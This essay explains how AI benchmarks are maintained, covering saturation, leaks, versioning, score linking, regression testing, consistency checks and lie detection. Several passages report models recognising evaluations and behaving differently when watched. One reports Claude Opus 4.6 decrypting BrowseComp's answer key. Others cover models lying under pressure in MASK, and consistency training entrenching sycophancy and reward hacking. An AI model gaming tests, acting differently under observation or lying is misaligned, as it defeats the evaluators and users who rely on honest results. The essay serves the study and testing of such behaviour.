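A test is saturated when the leading models' scores have become too close for it to separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 language benchmarks to be highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a simpler standard and found that at least one model had reached 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks, including nearly all those released before 2025.

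The figure of 29 depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate margins of error as if a test with n questions had only √n. On a 400-question test with scores near 90%, they would count the test as highly saturated if the top five models were within about 5.7 points of each other. With the ordinary standard error, the limit would be about 1.3 points. Their method also gives large tests less of an advantage than the ordinary standard error would, but larger tests still come out as less saturated, partly because the formula includes their size. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

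FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, shows how quickly a very hard test can saturate. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had by then solved every problem at least once, and that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, had called it saturated.

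The two scores come from different versions of the test, which exaggerates the rise. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision on 12 June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. If correct solutions to those 19 problems earned no credit, a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the old version. The new version has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one.

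Progress was still very fast. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Leaks are also unlikely to explain most of it. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. With so few problems, that difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, so it can't rule out a leak. Anthropic's Fable 5 is stronger evidence, because it scored 87.8% on the new version, according to figures compiled by the software company Vellum, and Anthropic did not have OpenAI's exclusive access.

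Fourteen months also overstates how long the test was useful for comparing the best models. At 5%, the leading model had solved only two or three problems, too few for a reliable ranking, and at 97.6% almost no problems were left. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe Epoch's harder successor, which uses 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Scores on it start low again, at 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% for the four other systems.

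A consistency suite made of easy questions may saturate quickly. In April 2026, o4-mini failed only 11 of CRTBench's 350 families, so a maintainer should have replacements ready within a year. Since consistency checks need no answer key, the replacements can include questions about unsolved conjectures.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could recognise evaluations, using a mixture of 746 transcripts from evaluations and from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

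A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of their written reasoning traces in every condition, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. A model that notices a test may also not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes experiments on 37 open models in which recognising a test and changing behaviour often did not occur together. Claude Opus 4.6, however, identified BrowseComp as the test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, according to a summary in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

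Telling a model how it will be scored may affect its behaviour more than telling it that it is being tested. In *HarvestBench* (2026), AI agents play a game in which they can run over animals. Telling Anthropic's Sonnet that the game was an evaluation cut the share of animals it killed from 19% to 10%, but had no significant effect on Haiku. When told that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models killed fewer than 1%.

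None of these experiments measured consistency, but a suite can include its own check. A tester can run 50 families normally, then with a note that the answers must agree with each other, and then inside ordinary requests, such as help with a travel article about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the score is much higher with the note, the model can be more consistent than it usually is. If the score is lower in the ordinary requests, the suite's normal score is probably too high.

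### Version numbers for everything

The software that runs the test needs a version number as well as the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, when the software let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A reader who saw only "ARC-AGI-3" beside each score might think the model had changed.

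The questions, prompt, settings and grader should each have a separate version number, so a result might be labelled "questions 2.1, prompt 1.3, settings 1.0, grader 1.2". Any change to the text, however small, should get a new number. Epoch AI's page for the new FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example because it gives the full prompt, the output limits and the exact versions of the mathematical software that a model can use. Epoch also keeps the earlier results online, under the title *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

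### Sealed twins, seeded templates and anchor families

A sealed twin set is a second set of families that the maintainer doesn't publish. Each sealed family has the same relation, format and difficulty as a public family, but different content. For example, the twin of the family about parcels that need a signature might be about library books that need a reservation. A model that does much better on the public families than on their twins has probably memorised some of the public ones. With 200 families in each set and scores near 85%, the gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the comparison can detect only a large leak.

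A gap of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, both halves improved equally, so comparing them would not have revealed the leak. A twin set can expose memorised answers but not practice on the same kind of question. To check for practice, the maintainer can add a smaller sealed group of questions written by different people using different templates. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there.

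A sealed set also becomes less secret with use, because a tester who runs it on a closed model sends every question to the provider. The maintainer should run it rarely, under terms that bar the provider from training on the inputs, then publish it after a set period and replace it. The maintainer should also publish a cryptographic hash of the file at the start. This is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes, so readers can later verify that nobody altered the questions.

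Templates make questions easier to replace. A program can fill in "Every parcel over [limit] kg needs a signature. This parcel weighs [weight] kg." with random numbers and work out the answers. The random generator starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who runs the same program with the same seed gets the same questions. The maintainer can publish one seed, keep another secret and choose a new one each year. The record should include the program's version, since a software update can change the questions that a seed produces. The program should keep new numbers in the same range as the old ones to avoid the change in difficulty that affected GSM-Symbolic.

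*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some evidence that generating new questions helps avoid ones that models have already seen. The researchers hid a wrong answer option and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to reproduce its exact wording, which a model can rarely do without having seen the question. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. New questions from an old template still don't prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 templated benchmarks and 46 others.

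Anchor families stay the same in every version. In a suite of 400 families, about 100 anchors is reasonable, spread over the test types in the same proportions as the whole suite and divided between the public and sealed sets. Any two models that answered the anchors under the same settings can be compared directly, even if they came out years apart. If a new model improves far more on the public anchors than on the sealed ones, the public anchors have probably leaked.

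### Linking scores from two versions

Suppose a maintainer replaces one set of 400 families with another. Model A scores 84 on the old set and 80 on the new one. Model B, which came out later, scores 86 on the new set and never took the old one. There are several ways to estimate B's old score:

| Method | Calculation | B on the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference | 86 + (84 − 80) | 90.0 |
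| Scale the errors | 100 − 14 × (16 / 20) | 88.8 |
| Shift the log odds | ln(0.86/0.14) + ln(0.84/0.16) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.087, converted back to a percentage | 89.0 |

Adding the difference is the simplest method, but it would turn a score of 98 into 102. The other two methods can't give a score above 100. For a score of 86, the choice of method changes the result by only about a point.

A more serious problem is that nobody can tell from A's scores alone why A did worse on the new set:

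| Possible reason | B's likely score on the old set |
|---|---|
| The new questions are harder for every model | 89 or 90 |
| A had seen some of the old questions in training | About 86, if B had not |
| The new set has more questions of a kind that A finds hard and B doesn't | About 86 |
| The difference is chance | About 86 |

Chance is a realistic possibility. With 400 families in each set, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points.

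Several linking models show whether the shift is general. Suppose five models lose 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 points on the new set. Another five lose 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Both groups lose 4 points on average, but the first gives a much better prediction for a sixth model. With m linking models, the margin is:

margin = t × standard deviation of the shifts × √(1 + 1/m)

For five models, t is 2.78. B's estimated score on the old set is 90 ± 2 using the first group and 90 ± 7 using the second. These margins assume that B resembles the linking models, so the linking models should come from several developers and include at least one about as strong as B. A report should give B's score of 86 on the new set as the result and label any figure for the old set as an estimate.

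The same idea extends to many tests if there is more overlap. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time.

### Rerunning the suite at each update

Regression testing means running the same tests after every update to find what used to work and no longer does. An early attempt with language models shows how bad scoring can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and first reported that accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number tested was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same drop without losing any mathematical ability.

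The study also counted code as failing if it didn't run exactly as written, so the June version lost credit for adding formatting marks around its code. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) cites the study's later figures for prime numbers, which are 84% in March and 51% in June. The revised test had equal numbers of primes and non-primes, so a model would score about 51% by giving the same answer every time. The behaviour had changed, but the original test greatly exaggerated GPT-4's loss of ability. Pairing each prime with a non-prime from the start would have exposed the problem.

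Newer studies compare versions question by question. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined updates to small open models. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, rose by 2.1 percentage points. But Qwen3 missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, while correctly answering about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On grade-school maths, where both versions were strong, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Many of the changes on MMLU-Pro therefore probably involved questions near the limit of what the models knew.

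Cacioli asked each question ten times, which helps separate real changes from random variation. Between versions of the same two Qwen models, accuracy rose on 306 of 2,000 questions and fell on 254. Cacioli counted a difference of at least two right answers in ten as a change, which is a generous threshold. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, they will differ by at least two about half the time. But 84% of the changed questions shifted by at least four answers in ten, so most of the changes are probably real. In a comparison of two Llama versions, single runs missed 42% of the changes that Cacioli found with repeated runs, and 25% of the changes that single runs did show were not found with repeated runs.

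Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would go wrong after an update, using signals such as the model's confidence. No signal worked best for every task and update, so rerunning the suite is still the safest approach.

After a model update, the main output should be a list of families that went from pass to fail, even when the total is unchanged. Suppose both versions pass 320 of 400 families, but the update loses 24 and gains 24. To estimate how many of the losses are noise, the tester can run the old version twice. If the second run loses nine families and gains nine, roughly 15 of the 24 losses probably come from the update. The tester should then rerun the 24 lost families several times on both versions, because some passed the first time by luck.

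Even two runs of the same model can reach the same total by solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four of them in both, according to the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch's own software, so the change of settings may have contributed to the difference.

### When a model, grader or question changes

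Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can ask it new questions. A tester should therefore save every full reply, not just the score. The tester can then rescore the replies if the answer key turns out to be wrong, and can compare the replies to anchor families with those of later models. Before a model is withdrawn, the tester should also run it on the newest set so that it can serve as a linking model.

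A model can change while keeping the same name. To detect this, a tester can run 40 anchor families every week and compare the answers with those from the first week. If two runs on the same day differ on 2% of answers but the weekly runs start to differ from the first week's on 9%, something has changed in the model or the service. Using a dated model version reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a provider can change the software around the model.

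The models used as graders also change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant a text was to a search query, using the same instructions each time. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human judges fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset. With a different set of instructions, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A newer judge is therefore not always better, and a prompt that works well with one version may work badly with the next.

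Even a better grader can change the results of old comparisons. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but Yu and colleagues still report a 5.7% rate of judgments going from right to wrong. They also cite a commercial toxicity-rating service whose updates changed earlier results, including how models ranked. A maintainer should keep a few hundred replies graded by people, test every new grader on them, and regrade the saved replies of older models before comparing them with new ones.

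Wording errors can survive careful review. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them in May 2026. The June revision corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems across all four tiers (42%).

### Rules for correcting and retiring families

The maintainer should write these rules before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular model:

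| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong but the wording is sound | Correct the key, rescore all saved replies and record the change |
| The wording is faulty | Retire the family, give its replacement a new number, and leave both out of comparisons between versions |
| A model reproduces the family's text without seeing it | Remove the family from every model's main score and generate a replacement from a new seed |
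| Every leading model has passed it for a year | Move it to a separate regression set |
| Every leading model fails it | Have two people check it again, and keep it if it is sound |

Only the first of these repairs preserves the old results. If the wording changes, saved replies answer the old question, and rescoring them would be misleading. If a family contains a faulty variant, the maintainer should remove the whole family from the comparison, because a family of four variants is easier to pass than a family of five.

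Reviewers should check a random sample of the families that models pass, as well as the families they fail. Reviewing only the failures would inflate scores, because it would remove faulty questions that models wrongly fail but keep faulty questions that they pass by accident.

Families that every model passes no longer help to rank models, but they can still reveal a fault in an update. They can form a regression set that runs automatically at every update, with a person reading any new failure. If a model passes all 400 families in such a set, its failure rate on similar families is probably below 0.75%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests when none fail.

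## What consistency scores say about truth and honesty

Consistency checks need no answer key, so testers can use them on questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as who will win an election in 2032 or whether a defendant would reoffend on bail. Fluri and colleagues argue in a forum post that testers should develop such checks now, before AI systems surpass the people judging them at many tasks.

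In their main experiment, Fluri and colleagues had Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, evaluate positions on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win), then compared positions that should have the same value:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluations over 0.05 apart | Over 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
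| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. In one case, flipping or rotating the board changed the engine's estimate of a player's chance of winning by 69 percentage points, so at least one of the two estimates was wrong by about 35 points or more. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, which fits the idea that stronger players are more consistent. A program that deliberately searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

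Such errors can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning but recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%. The failures on boards without pawns matter less because such positions are rare in expert games.

The same method exposed faults in two tasks closer to ordinary use. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail but granted it when the criminal record was made worse. GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated the rule for denials in 10.9% of cases and Bayes' rule in 58.8%. The second figure is so much higher partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the error on Bayes' rule, so a gap of 0.04 between two products counted as a strong violation, compared with a gap of 0.2 for denials.

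### How closely consistency tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions were about mid-2024 events with known outcomes. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between consistency violations, measured by guaranteed betting profit, and Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

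| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Claim and denial | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

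The 0.92 is the highest of 20 correlations, so chance probably inflated it, and the 0.71 on the other set of questions is a safer estimate. The negative correlations are also weak evidence, because eight models in two setups make at most 16 forecasters. With 16, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.73 to 0.17.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. The last row of the table suggests that this explains much of the correlation between the two. A model's MMLU score predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten checks combined, even though MMLU has nothing to do with the future. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical sampling, did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency with the product rule seems to be informative about forecasting skill, but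 results from a dozen or so forecasters from one year can't show that the relationship will hold for newer models. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a test over a longer period.

### Correcting forecasts to make them consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with the adjusted GPT-4o mini forecasts mentioned earlier. Their program took a question, generated a related one, asked the model both, and moved the two forecasts to the nearest pair that obeyed the consistency rule. If the model gave 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to a paraphrase, the program returned about 0.55.

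This does not guarantee consistency even on the rule in use. When someone asks the paraphrase directly, the program paraphrases it again, producing a third wording. If the model gives that wording 0.7, the program answers about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.10 apart. Repeating the procedure in up to four layers further reduced violations of the chosen rules, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other rules.

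The lack of improvement in accuracy is surprising at first, because there is a theorem that seems to promise one. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an older result showing that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones improves their average Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial:

| | Claim | Denial | Average Brier score if the claim is true | If it is false |
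|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The gain is certain but tiny, even though the original probabilities were 0.2 too high in total. It also applies only to the average over both questions. If the claim is true, the forecast for the claim gets worse, falling from 0.7 to 0.6. The adjustment spreads the error across both answers and does not identify which one was wrong.

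Fluri and colleagues found something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, the rate of strong violations on denials fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The rates for paraphrases and Bayes' rule rose slightly.

### Training models to be consistent

Training changes the model itself, so it could have deeper effects than correcting answers afterwards. Pres and colleagues propose adding a reward for consistency to the ordinary training objective:

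total = ordinary objective + λ × consistency

The number λ sets the weight of the consistency term. Pres and colleagues warn against using that term alone, because a model could satisfy it with vague or overcautious answers. They also leave open whether the training would make models too rigid in tasks where the right answer depends on context.

Dragonevskiy's experiments, published in September 2026, show what happens without enough of the ordinary objective. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions and penalised it by the guaranteed profit that a bettor could make from its answers. For a claim and its denial, this profit is half the distance of their sum from 1. A later version added an anchor, which scored the model's probabilities against statements of known truth:

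| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profit on a claim and its denial | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |
| Training runs | – | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The penalty alone nearly eliminated contradictions, but two of the four runs collapsed and did no better than guessing on the chains. Some of the collapsed answers were close to 0.5, while others were confident and consistent but unrelated to the truth. The training worked reliably only with the anchor, which supplied an answer key. Eight of ten runs with the anchor met the standard for stability, and the average drop in accuracy disappeared. This later version also kept the best checkpoint from each run, which may explain part of the improvement.

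Violations of transitivity also fell, although the penalty did not cover them. But one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed under the same settings. A small follow-up with different settings had no collapses.

The larger Qwen models that had not gone through this training looked almost perfectly coherent on the study's main measure, but they also gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost everything, including claims about invented people and objects. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent improvement with size is models "getting more confidently degenerate with scale". SmolLM3, a non-Qwen model in the study, was much less certain about invented facts than real ones, so the problem may be specific to some model families. Any suite could check for it by comparing a model's confidence on real and invented facts, which takes little extra work.

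*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that rewarding agreement adds little when the right answers are known. It reports that adding a bonus for agreement to a reward for correct answers changed the direction of the training updates by only about 3 degrees, because the majority answer was nearly always correct.

Agreement has more influence on training when the right answers are unknown, but it can reinforce mistakes. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that sample several answers to one question and reward the model for converging on one final answer. If all 16 samples agree, the model gets the maximum reward even if that answer is wrong.

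Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the same danger with bad behaviour instead of wrong answers. They took open models, deliberately trained each to have one fault, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table covers 160 to 175 runs for each fault:

| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
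| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and so breaks down under pressure to be consistent, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable habit that the training strengthens. Consistency may account for less of the improvement than it seems to, because retraining models on their own answers, without selecting for agreement, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs.

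The sycophancy result is also less alarming for ordinary chatbots than it looks in the table. In one comparison, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in base models but hardly changed it in models already trained to follow instructions. Earlier research on ordinary models found that consistency training could reduce sycophancy. The training seems to strengthen whatever a model already does reliably, so its effect depends on how the model behaved beforehand.

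Readers of a suite's results should ask, above all, whether the developer trained the model on the relations it tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on a consistency measure without becoming more accurate. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) also reports that models trained on consistent examples tended to generalise poorly to scenarios they had not seen, which led the researchers to use reinforcement learning instead. Suite designers should therefore keep some of the relations, as well as some of the questions, unpublished.

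### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false answer is a lie only if the model is withholding a better one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses consistency to identify that better answer. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, the tester asks about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the tester treats them as the model's belief.

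| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | False | Lie |
| Consistent and false | The same false answer | Honest but inaccurate |
| Consistent | Avoids the question | Evasion, not a lie |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief, so not a lie |

This method separates honesty from accuracy much better than a factual quiz does. Among ten leading models tested in early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of clear cases, which supports the method.

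The last row of the table makes overall lie rates hard to compare, because an example can't count as a lie if the model's neutral answers are inconsistent. Suppose one model gives consistent neutral answers on 50% of the examples and lies on 60% of those, while another gives them on 90% and lies on 50% of those. Their overall lie rates are 30% and 45%, so the first looks more honest even though it lies more often when it has a belief to contradict. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, which could explain part of their higher lie rates. Ren and colleagues also calculate rates that exclude the inconsistent cases, which are fairer for comparing models.

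The second row is a limit of the method itself. Consistency tests cannot distinguish a model that has learned to give the same false answer in every situation from one that is sincerely mistaken. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the tests could help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is reasonable for a lie improvised under pressure. For example, a model that claims the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1947 but then says it was 50 years old in 1987 has contradicted itself, because a bridge opened in 1947 would have been 40.

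The assumption is weaker when a capable model tells a practised lie. The dependency tests described earlier ask a model to suppose that the bridge opened in 1967 and work out its age from that date. A model that passes them can reason consistently from a false premise, and it would need the same skill to maintain a false story. Africa and Mani expect deliberate deception to be coherent, and therefore think consistency training might strengthen it, but they did not test this.

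*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training for a different kind of consistency, between what a model says about its own behaviour and what it does. If a model says that it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, the training can make it either refuse or say that it complies. Either change makes the description accurate, but only refusing makes the behaviour safer.

### Whether inconsistent answers show a lack of beliefs

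Ren and colleagues' label "no belief" reflects a disputed interpretation of inconsistent answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) defend a similar approach, in which a model believes a claim if its answers consistently affirm it when asked, so a model whose answers keep changing has no belief. They asked older models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, and found that some models answered such sets quite coherently. They acknowledge that answers to questions give only a narrow view of a model, and that consistency in one format may not carry over to another.

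The opposing explanation is that the test was flawed. Dragonevskiy's study had three such faults. In one, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", so the program recorded answers the wrong way round. In another, the model's reasoning mode used up the first word of the reply, where the program looked for the answer. The third was a numbered-choice format whose results barely correlated with those of the other two formats. Comparing formats revealed all three faults, which a filter for unusable replies had missed. Ahmad and colleagues' result for Arabic also supports this explanation, because Llama-3B's internal activity separated true claims from false ones far better than its verdicts did.

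Dragonevskiy also explains how a model could give inconsistent answers because it predicts its training text accurately, without any fault in its knowledge or in the tester's work. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who accept a claim and half from authors who reject it. If those who accept it wrote 80% of the formal text and 20% of the informal text, a model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. Both probabilities match the share of that kind of text written by people who accept the claim, but they are inconsistent as answers to the same question. More text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, because the model already predicts it correctly.

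A tester can narrow down the cause of a disagreement by asking the same question several times in each of two formats that both work on easy facts. If the disagreement disappears in a better format, the way the question was asked caused it. If it persists, the model probably has no settled answer on that subject, though it may have one on others. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but a bettor's typical profit against it was 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, where the maximum is 0.5.

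Dragonevskiy infers from this that the model is inconsistent about what it doesn't know for sure. That is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.000 on mountains and rivers, and it is unlikely to know more geography than the larger version. Persistent inconsistency is therefore better evidence that a model lacks a belief than consistency is that it has one. A report can avoid the dispute about belief by recording "no stable answer to these prompts" instead of "no belief".
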